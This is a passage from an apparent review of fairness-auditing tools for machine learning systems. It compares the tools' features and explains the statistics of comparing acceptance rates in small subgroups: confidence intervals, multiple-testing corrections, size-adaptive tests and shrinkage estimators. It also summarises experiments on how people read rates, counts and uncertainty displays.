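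FairVis's built-in measures also leave out the acceptance rate. Users can add their own formula, or work it out from the other figures:

acceptance rate = recall × share of positive answers + false positive rate × share of negative answers

For example, the crude lending system described at the start accepted half of each group. In the first group, it chose only good payers, so recall is 50/80, or 62.5%, and the false positive rate is zero. In the second, it picked at random, so both rates are about 50%. FairVis's standard plots would show these clear differences, but a user would have to calculate the acceptance rates to discover that they are equal.

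FairCompass builds on FairVis and fills this gap. It adds a decision tree that leads users to a fairness measure through questions about the law, the purpose of the system and possible explanations for a difference. If that measure is statistical parity, the user specifies which outcome is favorable, and FairCompass draws a bar chart of the rates for the current subgroups. These charts are in a separate tab from the strip plots, but the subgroups carry over between tabs, and users can save sets of subgroups for later.

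Liu and colleagues demonstrate it with an imaginary analyst who examines income predictions by sex and occupation. Among managers, she finds a 34-point gap between men and women in the share predicted to earn over $50,000. She chooses managers partly because there are many of them. Later, she compares men and women who work 40, 45 or 50 hours a week because those groups are the largest. Choosing large groups is a sensible way to avoid unreliable rates, but it depends on the analyst's judgment and leaves the smaller groups unexamined.

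### The tools side by side

The table lists different views of the same tool separately. For the research prototypes, it describes the published versions, which their developers may not have maintained. A dash means the documentation or review does not mention the feature.

| Tool and view | Attribute limit | Subgroup size shown | Minimum-size filter | Intervals shown | Form of display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
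| Aequitas, web version | One | No subgroups | – | No | Ratios with pass or fail |
| DiscriLens | One sensitive attribute, plus others to match people on | Yes, one symbol per person | – | No | Filled and empty symbols |
| FairSight | One | No subgroups | – | No | Ranked list and charts |
| What-If Tool, performance view | Two | Yes | – | No | Table and error charts |
| What-If Tool, Datapoint Editor | Two for the grid, more by position and color | Only as dots | – | No | Grid of dots |
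| Responsible AI Dashboard, saved cohorts | None stated | Yes | – | No | Table and bar chart |
| Responsible AI Dashboard, feature cohorts | Unclear | Yes | – | No | Table, bar chart and largest gap |
| Responsible AI Dashboard, error heat map | Two | – | – | No | Colored grid |
| Responsible AI Dashboard, error tree | None stated | Yes | Yes | No | Tree |
| Fairlearn | None stated | On request | – | On request | Table produced by code |
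| Fiddler, older interface | Several allowed, no maximum stated | – | – | – | One ratio, with charts or tables |
| FairVis | None | In detailed comparison | Yes | No | Strip plots and paired bars |
| FairCompass, measures tab | None stated | – | – | – | Bar and scatter plots |

FairHIL's limit of three attributes is therefore in the middle of the range. The more common shortcoming is the lack of confidence intervals. Fairlearn is the only tool in the table known to provide them for subgroup rates, and it requires programming. The Responsible AI Dashboard shows confidence intervals in its causal analysis, but those are for the estimated effects of attributes on an outcome and do not help a user compare two acceptance rates.

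### Whether people use these functions

A list of a tool's functions is not evidence that people use them, or use them well. Wexler and colleagues originally hoped that journalists and activists would use the What-If Tool, but found that it needed a trained model and a dataset, so they designed it for people with some experience of machine learning. In two of their three case studies, professionals discovered software bugs, one by editing individual records and looking at charts of a single attribute's effect, and the other by comparing two versions of a model. Neither discovery involved dividing people into subgroups.

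The developers wrote the example scenarios in the FairVis and FairCompass papers. The scenarios show that a careful person could find a gap with the tool, but the developers already knew which attributes to select. A new user might never touch the size slider, or might set it high to reduce clutter without noticing which groups it had hidden.

Lenders and Calders criticize the small usability studies that some developers have run, because the participants were university students with a computer science background and the tasks were tailored to each tool. One task in the FairSight study was to quantify how fair a ranking was, which only required participants to find a number on the screen. Lenders and Calders recommend more general tasks and suggest a method from research on explaining AI decisions, in which Kaur and others altered a model's predictions and tested how well people could find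 the problem.

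## Why percentages from small subgroups are hard to compare

A tool that shows only percentages displays 60% for both 6 acceptances out of 10 applicants and 600 out of 1,000. If the bank had decided one application differently, the first rate would have been 50% or 70%, while the second would have changed by 0.1 percentage points. Many of the tools in the previous section show how many people are in a subgroup, but almost none show how much its rate could vary by chance.

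### A range around each rate

A confidence interval is a range around an observed rate. Statisticians construct it so that, over many repeated samples, a stated share of such ranges (usually 95%) contains the underlying rate. Here, the underlying rate is the share the system would accept if a very large number of similar people applied. The Wilson interval is a common version, and its two ends are

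[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of applicants, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 of 10, this gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. For 600 of 1,000, it gives 57% to 63%.

A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works well for large groups but is unreliable for very small ones. If the bank refused all three applicants from a subgroup, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, although three refusals are too few to show that the bank would never accept such a person. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 56%. This is still a little too narrow, because a system with an underlying acceptance rate of 60% would refuse three applicants in a row about 6% of the time.

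In the loan table at the start, the bank accepted 38 of 100 foreign women, and the interval is 29% to 48%. Three acceptances out of eight also round to 38%, but the interval is 14% to 69%, which includes the 60% rate for men. The 54.2% that surprised a loan officer using FairHIL would have an interval of 35% to 72% if it came from 24 applications, and 48% to 60% if it came from 240.

If a bank's table covers every application it received, the 38% is exact as a record of past decisions. The interval matters when someone uses that record to judge how the system treats such applicants in general, because a slightly different set of people could easily have applied.

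Two rates can also differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the gap between them has to be tested directly. The intervals for foreigners (42.2% to 55.9%) and citizens (55.6% to 62.4%) overlap slightly, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 18 points and excludes zero. For the gap to disappear, both rates would have to be off by nearly their full margin of error in opposite directions, which is less likely than either error alone.

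### False alarms under the four-fifths rule

Suppose a system accepts 60% of the reference group, and its underlying rate for a subgroup of 10 is also 60%. The subgroup's impact ratio falls below 0.8 if its observed rate is under 48%, which for 10 people means four acceptances or fewer. The probability of this is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10 − k), for k from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.17

The four-fifths rule would therefore flag this subgroup about 17% of the time, even though the system treats it the same as everyone else. With 20 such independent subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.834^20, or about 97%. If each subgroup had 100 applicants, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.6% for a single subgroup and 11% for at least one of the 20.

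This calculation assumes the reference rate is exactly 60%. If a tool instead uses the highest observed rate as the reference, as people often do with the four-fifths rule, the problem gets much worse. Among 20 subgroups of 10 with the same underlying rate of 60%, the highest observed rate will be 80% or more about 97% of the time. When it is, a subgroup with 6 acceptances out of 10 has an impact ratio of at most 0.75 and fails the rule.

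The rule also misses real gaps in small subgroups. If a subgroup of 10 had an underlying acceptance rate of 38%, as foreign women at the bank appear to have, the bank would still accept five or more of the 10 about 32% of the time. The subgroup would then pass against a reference rate of 60%.

### Small subgroups at both ends of a list

The standard deviation of an acceptance rate measures the typical size of its chance variation. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the underlying rate and n is the number of applicants. At an underlying rate of 60%, it is about 15 percentage points for 10 applicants, 5 for 100 and 2.4 for 400. Halving it takes four times as many applicants.

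Suppose a tool lists 20 subgroups of 10 applicants and a few of 400, all with an underlying acceptance rate of 60%. The lowest observed rate among the small subgroups will almost always be 40% or less and the highest 80% or more, while the rates for the large ones will mostly be between 55% and 65%. If the tool sorts by rate, small subgroups will fill both ends of the list and the large ones will be in the middle, even though the system treats them all alike.

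This is a problem for FairHIL's cards, which put the lowest rate first. Sorting by the upper end of the confidence interval would work better. The upper end is 48% for foreign women and 56% for a subgroup of three applicants, all rejected, so foreign women would come first.

Extreme rates in small subgroups also tend to move back toward the average in later data. If a bank adjusted its system for the subgroup with the lowest acceptance rate, that rate would probably rise the next month even if the adjustment had no effect. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they ask whether a drug works better in some patients than in others. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists low precision, multiple testing and over-interpretation of extreme estimates among the problems, even when a trial has only 10 to 30 subgroups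 that the researchers chose in advance.

### The cost of testing many subgroups

A significance test calculates how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if there were no real gap. Researchers usually call a gap significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. With 20 independent tests and no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest it for subgroups that do not overlap, and warn that overlapping ones need more care. The guarantee still holds when subgroups overlap, but the correction can then be stricter than necessary.

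The correction can become very strict after a large search. In the loan table, the gap between foreign women and all other applicants has a p-value of about 0.00004, well below the Bonferroni limit of 0.00625 for the table's eight groups. But if an auditor had searched the 333,255 groups counted in an earlier section for a bank with 26 attributes, the limit would be 0.00000015, and the same gap would fail. A subgroup of 10 could not pass that limit even if the bank refused all 10 applicants, because at a 60% acceptance rate this happens by chance about once in 10,000 times. An auditor who already suspects that the bank treats foreign women badly should therefore test that comparison separately, before searching for others.

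The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 5% × rank ÷ number of tests, and flags that group and every group ranked before it. For independent tests, this limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5%. A list of 40 flagged subgroups might include a couple of mistakes, which is acceptable if someone will investigate each subgroup, but less so if the list is used to make accusations.

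The choice of test also matters. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) ran simulations that combined several tests with this correction and counted false flags and missed violations. One of its tests detected more real violations than a standard t test, and the advantage was larger on skewed data.

### A test that adapts to size

Many fairness audits compare a gap with a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points, whatever the size of the subgroup. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether chance could plausibly explain the gap between a subgroup's acceptance rate and everyone else's.

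For large subgroups, they use a Wald test, which adds up the chance variation in the two rates:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the acceptance rate and number of applicants in the subgroup, and p₂ and n₂ are the same figures for everyone else. The bank accepted 38% of the 100 foreign women and 59.1% of the other 900 applicants. The gap is −21.1 percentage points, with an interval of −31.2 to −11.1. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant.

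The Wald test has the same weakness as the simple interval for a single rate. When a system accepts nobody in a tiny subgroup, the formula gives zero for the chance variation in that subgroup's rate. For small counts, Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian test, which combines the data with a starting assumption called a prior.

The Bayesian test divides all applicants into four counts, which are accepted and refused people in the subgroup and accepted and refused people outside it. The default prior in effect adds one imaginary person to each count. The software then draws many sets of four probabilities that are plausible given these counts, calculates the acceptance gap for each set, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps, called a credible interval. If this interval excludes zero, the test reports a significant gap.

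The method switches from the Bayesian test to the Wald test when the smallest of the four counts is at least 30. A subgroup of 300 with only 20 acceptances would therefore still get the Bayesian test, while the 100 foreign women, with 38 acceptances and 62 refusals, get the Wald test. The exact threshold seems to matter little. On the Adult data, Ferrara and colleagues counted 1,159 significant gaps across all their test runs with a threshold of 1, 1,118 with a threshold of 5, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with every threshold they tried from 10 to 1,000.

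The table shows the intervals for four groups in the Adult data, where a favorable decision is a prediction of high income. The figures are gaps in percentage points.

| Group | People | Wald | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
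| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For the larger groups, all three methods give nearly the same intervals. For the two girls, the Wald and bootstrap intervals are just over a point wide, which is far too narrow for a group of two. Bootstrapping fails here because resampling two unfavorable predictions can only produce more unfavorable predictions. Fairlearn's bootstrapped intervals can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty for very small subgroups.

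Because there are only two girls, the Bayesian interval for them depends heavily on the prior. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data instead, the upper end of the interval fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7, depending on how much weight they gave that prior. Under either prior, the sensible conclusion is that there is too little data to settle the question.

### How large a gap has to be

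Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how many refusals a subgroup must have before the test can detect a disadvantage. For a subgroup of 10, the minimum is 6 if the system refuses 30% of people overall, 8 if it refuses 40%, and 9 if it refuses 50%. At 50%, a subgroup with 8 refusals would have an acceptance rate of 20% against 50% overall, an impact ratio of 0.4, but the difference would still not be significant.

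Detecting a disadvantage is harder still when a system refuses most people. If it refuses 90% overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the result can count as evidence of a disadvantage. Ferrara (2026) calls the range below that size a "no-power zone" in his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. For an employer with ten applicants for every job, many combinations of attributes would fall in this zone.

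Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points by training models on the Adult and COMPAS data, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test sets 20 times. They examined race, age and sex separately and in every combination. In some small COMPAS subgroups, the gap exceeded the threshold in every split, but the interval was too wide to exclude zero. In another small subgroup, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half the splits, depending only on who was in the test set, but their test never found a violation. In the Adult data, by contrast, one large group had a gap that was under 10 points but clearly significant.

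They also could not find a threshold for Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted gap that separated the significant gaps from the others. The methods disagree in these comparisons, and the examples make it fairly clear why. The comparisons cannot show how often the new test is right, because nobody knows the underlying rates in the Adult or COMPAS data.

The test has a weakness in large groups too. Because it tests whether the gap is exactly zero, even a gap of half a percentage point becomes statistically significant with enough data. The 1978 employment guidelines avoided this by considering practical as well as statistical significance.

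### Significant excess

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, replaces the yes-or-no result with a number called the significant excess. This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The paper uses Ferrara and colleagues' intervals. The table applies the measure to the loan data, with a subgroup of 10 added for comparison.

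| Group | Gap to everyone else | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −6.0 points | −12.1 to +0.1 | 0 |
| Foreigners | −10.0 points | −17.7 to −2.3 | 2.3 points |
| Foreign women | −21.1 points | −31.2 to −11.1 | 11.1 points |
| Ten applicants, four accepted | −17.2 points | about −41 to +12 | 0 |

The subgroup of 10 would come second in a list sorted by the raw gap, but when the list is sorted by significant excess, it comes after foreigners, whose gap is smaller but is based on 200 applications. Significant excess also keeps a trivial gap in a very large group from looking serious, because it can never be larger than the gap.

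To score a whole system, the paper averages the significant excess over all groups, which gives about 2 points for the eight groups in the loan table. This average is a poor summary for an audit of many combinations, because adding a few hundred tiny subgroups with a score of zero would bring it close to zero without changing anything for foreign women.

The paper also counted significant gaps in models trained on three public datasets, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It measured the rate at which the model correctly classified people with a favorable true outcome. On average, it found significant gaps in about 61 of 221 subgroups in the Adult data and 27 of 35 in COMPAS, but only 0.3 of 31 in German Credit, where it tested on half of the 1,000 records. Several of the earlier user studies used German Credit, so some of the subgroup gaps their participants saw may have been due to chance.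 Acceptance rates are more reliable than the rates measured here, though, because they use everyone in the subgroup.

A score of zero is weak evidence of fairness. In an experiment with artificial data, some subgroups had a real disadvantage of 15 percentage points. The gap was significant in about 9% of runs when a subgroup had 5 people who should have received a favorable decision, about half of runs when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120.

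### Borrowing information from other subgroups

The methods so far calculate a subgroup's rate from its own members and then describe the uncertainty. Another approach improves the estimate by also using data from people outside the subgroup. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes the two extremes. An auditor can use only the subgroup's own rate, which is right on average but varies a lot by chance in small groups, or give every subgroup the overall rate, which is stable but wrong for any subgroup whose true rate differs from it.

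Estimates that borrow information fall between these extremes. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses the formula

estimate = overall rate + w × (subgroup's rate − overall rate)

The weight w is τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n), where τ measures how much underlying rates differ between subgroups and σ²/n is the chance variation in a rate based on n people. Estimates for large subgroups stay close to their observed rates, while estimates for small ones move toward the overall rate, which is called shrinkage. The table applies the formula with an overall rate of 57%, assuming that underlying rates typically differ from it by 10 percentage points.

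| Subgroup | Observed rate | Weight on its own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign women, 38 of 100 accepted | 38% | 0.80 | 42% |
| A subgroup with 3 of 10 accepted | 30% | 0.29 | 49% |
| A subgroup with 0 of 3 accepted | 0% | 0.11 | 51% |

Sorting by the observed rate puts foreign women last of these three, but sorting by the estimate puts them first.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses results from other groups more selectively. Its method estimates each subgroup's rate as the sum of a common starting value, an adjustment for each of the subgroup's attributes, and an adjustment for their particular combination. An estimate for foreign women over 60 would therefore draw on the results for foreigners, for women and for people over 60. The method can also use other information,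 such as applicants' average income.

The software fits the model by minimizing the difference between the estimates and the observed rates, with more weight on larger subgroups, plus a penalty on the size of the adjustments. As the penalty increases from zero, the estimates move from the observed rates toward a single value for every subgroup. The software chooses the penalty by testing how well different settings predict data it held back.

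Herlihy and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true rate for every subgroup. They then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. One sample had 2,689 women, including 620 who were over 80, but only 6 who were both over 80 and Hispanic. Combining race, age and sex gave 32 subgroups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients.

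The estimates were considerably closer to the truth than the observed rates, with the largest improvement in subgroups of 25 or fewer. Simpler shrinkage methods did almost as well. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more data, but intervals for the smallest subgroups would still be wide. For example, an interval of 31% to 83% would shrink to about 42 points wide.

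Khodak and colleagues, including two researchers from the earlier study, extended the idea to customers who use the same model. If several banks bought the same credit-scoring system, each could share its subgroup sizes and rates without sharing any applications. In their tests, sharing improved accuracy for every type of data, even with only one additional customer. Different banks attract different applicants, so the method first estimates how relevant another customer's results are.

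Borrowing can shrink a real gap. The estimate for the subgroup with 3 acceptances out of 10 moved from 30% to 49% because most subgroups are closer to the average. If the bank does treat this subgroup much worse, the adjustment hides most of the evidence. The risk is greatest for gaps that don't show up when each attribute is considered separately. In the earlier example, men, women, nationals and foreigners all had a 60% acceptance rate, so the separate attributes would predict 60% for foreign women too. Only the penalized adjustment for their combination could move the estimate toward the true 40%.

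Herlihy and colleagues applied their method to speech recognition systems, where Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. The method moved both groups' rates toward the average. This shrinkage was larger when the researchers counted 105 speakers than when they counted 4,282 recordings. Counting speakers is safer because several recordings of one person are not independent evidence. The same would apply to a loan file in which some people had applied several times.

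Borrowing can also make the intervals too narrow. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test scores, found that a standard borrowing method gave efficient but overconfident estimates for subgroups. The paper's own method produced intervals that contained the true averages more often, but they were wider, and its estimates were somewhat less accurate. Still, there is evidence that shrinkage works outside simulations. The paper on medical subgroups cites results from identical drug trials, in which shrunken estimates from one trial could predict another's results better than unadjusted estimates could.

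A sensible display would therefore show the observed count next to any adjusted rate, such as "3 of 10 accepted, estimated rate 49%", so that users can see both the evidence and how much the method changed the rate.

### Subgroups too small to test

Minimum sizes and significance tests reduce false alarms, but they also make real disparities in the smallest subgroups easier to miss. Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts usually exclude such groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can combine people who have little in common. A minimum based on a share of the data, like the 2% cutoff in New York City's rules for hiring audits, can exclude a subgroup with more than a thousand members in a large enough dataset.

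A subgroup of 10 needs a much larger gap in acceptance rates than a subgroup of 1,000 to reach statistical significance. Significance tests therefore hold groups to different standards in practice, even though they apply the same rule to every group. Himmelreich and colleagues, who call for a single standard, respond by asking who should bear the burden of proof.

They describe two tests that require a minimum level of performance, such as 70% accuracy, for every group. The "optimist" test treats a system as fair unless the upper end of some group's interval is below 70%. The "pessimist" test treats it as unfair unless the lower end of every group's interval is above 70%. Suppose the system is right about 6 people in a subgroup of 10. The interval they use runs from about 35% to 85%, so the system passes the optimist test and fails the pessimist test. With 600 correct out of 1,000, it fails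 both.

The optimist's test gives an organization a reason not to collect data, because a group with few records rarely fails it. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on increasing amounts of data from 18 public datasets. The optimist's score generally rose as they added data, apparently because the models became more accurate. This reassures a developer who retrains the model, but not an auditor who collects more decisions from an unchanged system.

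The pessimist's test has the opposite problem, because it would reject almost any system in an audit of many combinations. If the system is right 80% of the time for a subgroup, that subgroup would need about 44 members to show that the accuracy is above 70%. Such a strict test may be appropriate for a high-stakes decision, where the organization could be required to gather evidence first. For most audits, allowing a third result, "too few to tell", seems better than labeling every subgroup "fair" or "unfair".

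Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, explain why this third result matters. An audit may find no problem because there is no disparity, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the subgroup was too small, and the printed report looks the same in each case. Herlihy and colleagues make a similar point about their hospital data, where wide intervals for missed cases meant that the samples were too small to show whether the model treated the groups equally. The distinction also has legal consequences. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court found the plaintiff's numbers too small.

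When a subgroup is too small to judge, an audit is more informative if it reports the smallest gap it could reliably have detected. For an acceptance rate near 60%, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 43 percentage points in a subgroup of 10, 14 points in a subgroup of 100, and 7 points in a subgroup of 400. Roy and colleagues found that the smallest detectable gap helps explain which gaps become significant. In their artificial medical data, the number of significant results for an attribute correlated more strongly with its gap divided by the smallest detectable gap (0.78) than with the size of the gap alone (0.56).

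Collecting more data is the most direct remedy, but it can be slow. A bank that receives 10 applications a year from a subgroup would need four years of data to halve the width of the interval, and the system might have changed by then. Himmelreich and colleagues also caution that privacy can be a good reason not to collect more data about a minority.

Acting on every gap may not help small subgroups much. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used artificial data to compare a training method that penalizes all gaps with one that concentrates on statistically supported ones. For the smallest disadvantaged subgroups, the first method reduced the gap by 9.0 points in the training data but only 3.7 points in new data. The second reduced it by 9.8 and 7.1 points. Most of the first method's improvement in the training data came from correcting chance gaps. But the paper acknowledges that the second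 method can also withhold a correction that a small subgroup needs.

For subgroups that are too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking at how the system makes decisions, including the features it uses, how a protected attribute could influence the outcome, and the organization's documented practices. The seniority rule and hiring history in the General Motors case are evidence of this kind. Ferrara describes training a second model to guess people's protected attributes from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the second model succeeds, this suggests that the first model uses different reasoning for different groups, even if their acceptance rates are equal. The method needs enough members of each group to train on, so it does not help with a subgroup of three. An auditor can instead read the three applications and check whether the bank accepted similar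 people from other subgroups.

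## Experiments on how people read rates and uncertainty

A loan officer who sees a rate of 38% might not ask how many people it covers, as someone trained in statistics would. Printing the number of people beside the percentage helps only if readers use it. Researchers can test whether they do by randomly assigning people to see the same data in different forms. Most of the relevant experiments come from psychology and research on charts, and few involve acceptance rates.

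### Counting winners instead of comparing odds

In a well-known task, people win a prize by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl has 1 red bean out of 10 (10%), and the large one has 8 out of 100 (8%). Most participants in a 1994 study by the psychologists Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein preferred the large bowl, according to *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*. Some people choose it even though they know the small one is better, as *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* explains. Psychologists call this ratio bias or denominator neglect, because people compare the numbers of red beans and neglect the totals.

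People who pay attention choose the higher of two probabilities more often, but many still choose the lower one. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* gave a similar choice to students and paid online workers. Among those who passed an attention check, 73.4% chose the higher probability, compared with 61.5% of those who failed it (an odds ratio of 1.73).

The same habit could mislead someone reading the loan table at the start. The bank refused 168 citizen women (42%) and 62 foreign women (62%), so a person who compared the counts instead of the rates would worry about the wrong subgroup. People also tend to weigh the cells of a two-by-two table unequally, according to *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*. They give the most weight to cases that confirm what they suspect and the least to cases with neither the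 suspected cause nor the effect. An auditor who suspected discrimination against foreign women would then focus on the 62 refusals and largely ignore the 532 acceptances among everyone else, although the comparison requires both.

A percentage protects against this mistake because the software has already done the division. A display should therefore show counts alongside percentages, not in place of them.

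The jelly bean task does not test whether people distrust small samples. Participants know exactly what is in each bowl, so they have nothing to estimate. Someone could work out both percentages correctly and still trust 3 acceptances out of 8 as much as 38 out of 100. *Heuristics and biases* treats these as separate skills, with eight problems on ratio bias and eight on the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable rates.

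### Words, bars and scatterplots

Psychologists have often found that people reason better with frequencies, such as "1 out of 4", than with percentages. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) expected this to apply to fairness. Their participants chose between two automated investors. One gave men and women the same return, while the other had a higher average return but paid one sex more.

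In the first experiment, with 1,326 people in the United States, participants chose the fair investor 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers are easier to subtract, while bars draw attention to the largest value. A second experiment, with 410 people, tested eight wordings and four styles of bar chart. The wording made little difference in most cases. Participants chose the fair investor slightly more often with bars (42.7%) than with text (41.0%).

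Gaba and colleagues caution against comparing the two experiments directly, because the second tested only two levels of bias. Still, the advantage for text disappeared in that narrower test, so it is a weak reason to prefer text. The small advantage for bars is no more convincing, because the researchers tested its significance on repeatedly resampled data, which can make a difference of under two points look far more certain than a sample of 410 people justifies. The choices also measure participants' preferences rather than their understanding, since someone could read both displays perfectly and still choose the biased investor for the higher return.

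In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), participants decided whether an algorithm should use particular attributes to predict reoffending or loan repayment. The researchers recruited 80 people and analyzed answers from 75 of them. Each person saw either scatterplots or written summaries, with or without the actual outcomes, and judged ten pairs of attributes.

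The effect of the display depended on the attribute. For loans, text roughly doubled the odds that participants would include a financial attribute such as loan amount, but more than halved the odds that they would include age. I calculated these changes from the paper's regression coefficients, and they are very uncertain because the sample was only 75. The lending data also lacked ages, so the researchers made them up by rescaling incomes. Still, the experiment shows that changing the display can alter which attributes people consider fair, without simply making them stricter or more lenient.

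Scatterplots were also hard to read. Participants who saw scatterplots split by outcome were the only group that did not tend to feel confident in their decisions, and several complained that they could not interpret the graphs.

Warnings had a clearer effect. In a third experiment by Gaba and colleagues, with 209 people, 38.0% of choices went to the fair investor when neither investor had a label. This rose to 54.2% when the researchers labeled the biased investor as unfair to one gender, and fell to 25.4% when they put the same label on the fair one. The screen showed the correct figures each time. This is worrying because tools that apply the four-fifths rule to small subgroups often raise alarms by chance alone, and many users would probably believe them.

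### Intervals around an average

An interval can make people less cautious about a number, rather than more, if they misunderstand what it covers. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared confidence intervals around an average with prediction intervals, which show where most individual results fall. With more data, a confidence interval narrows toward zero width, while a prediction interval stays about as wide as the spread of individual results.

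Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 meters for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. The researchers analyzed 1,743 responses. In the table, each group's caption described only the interval that group saw.

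| | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Average offer for the boulder | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The difference in estimated chances was 1.29 standard deviations, which is very large. The correct offer is the best one for a person who wants only to maximize average winnings. Adding both intervals to the caption reduced the difference in offers to 18 (72 against 54).

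A second experiment, with 1,830 responses, added two displays. For the same boulder, people offered 88 after seeing a confidence interval, 70 when the researchers drew that interval on a wider axis, 52 with a prediction interval and 49 with an animation of individual slides. When the researchers increased the true chance of winning from 57% to 76%, people's estimates rose by 10 points with the prediction interval or animation, but only 3 with the confidence interval. Expertise may not prevent this mistake, since *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* reports that highly trained experts overestimated effects when charts showed only the uncertainty in an average.

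Similar confusion can affect how readers judge the people a chart describes. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (Holder and Xiong, 2022) reports four experiments in which participants saw charts of differences between groups in outcomes such as pay or life expectancy. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with personal explanations (one group works harder) and external ones (one group works in more expensive restaurants), although the charts supported neither kind.

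| Experiment | People | Chart with higher agreement | Compared with | Difference for personal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | Bars | A dot for each person | 7.1 points (d = 0.32) |
| 2 | 434 | Averages only | Prediction intervals | 7.3 points (d = 0.33) |
| 3 | 281 | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | 5.1 points (d = 0.23) |
| 4 | 266 | Neither | Equal or unequal numbers of dots per group | Not significant |

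Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations. Charts that did not show the variation within groups made people somewhat more willing to blame or credit the groups themselves. The effects are small, and in the third experiment the interval's effect on personal explanations was not significantly larger than its effect on external ones. Only the fourth experiment varied group sizes, but its questions were about causes, so it cannot show whether people trusted the averages of smaller groups less.

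### What carries over to acceptance rates

Hofman and colleagues' results are compatible with using confidence intervals in fairness tools. Their participants had to predict a single slide, which a confidence interval is not designed for. An auditor usually wants to know the system's underlying acceptance rate, and a confidence interval is the right range for that. A prediction interval for one applicant would be useless, since the bank either accepts or refuses her.

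Users could still mistake an interval for a range of individual chances. The interval for foreign women in the loan table, 29% to 48%, describes only the average for the whole subgroup. In the earlier example with income bands, the bank accepted 30% of the women with lower incomes and 70% of those with higher incomes, and 70% is far outside the interval.

Charts can also exaggerate small differences between large subgroups. Suppose a system accepts 59% of one subgroup and 60% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each. Each interval is about 0.6 points wide, so the two do not touch, and on an axis from 58% to 61% the subgroups would look very different. An axis from 0% to 100% would show how small the gap is, although the wider axis in the boulder experiment only partly corrected people's estimates.

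Readers also often assume that overlapping intervals mean there is no significant difference, according to Hofman and colleagues' review of earlier work. In the loan table, the intervals for foreigners and citizens overlap even though the difference is significant. In one study, researchers and graduate students agreed with more than half of a set of false statements about confidence intervals. Showing uncertainty may also fail to help. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), people drew about equally accurate conclusions from scatterplots with and without a display of the sample's uncertainty.

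### Recent experiments with fairness feedback

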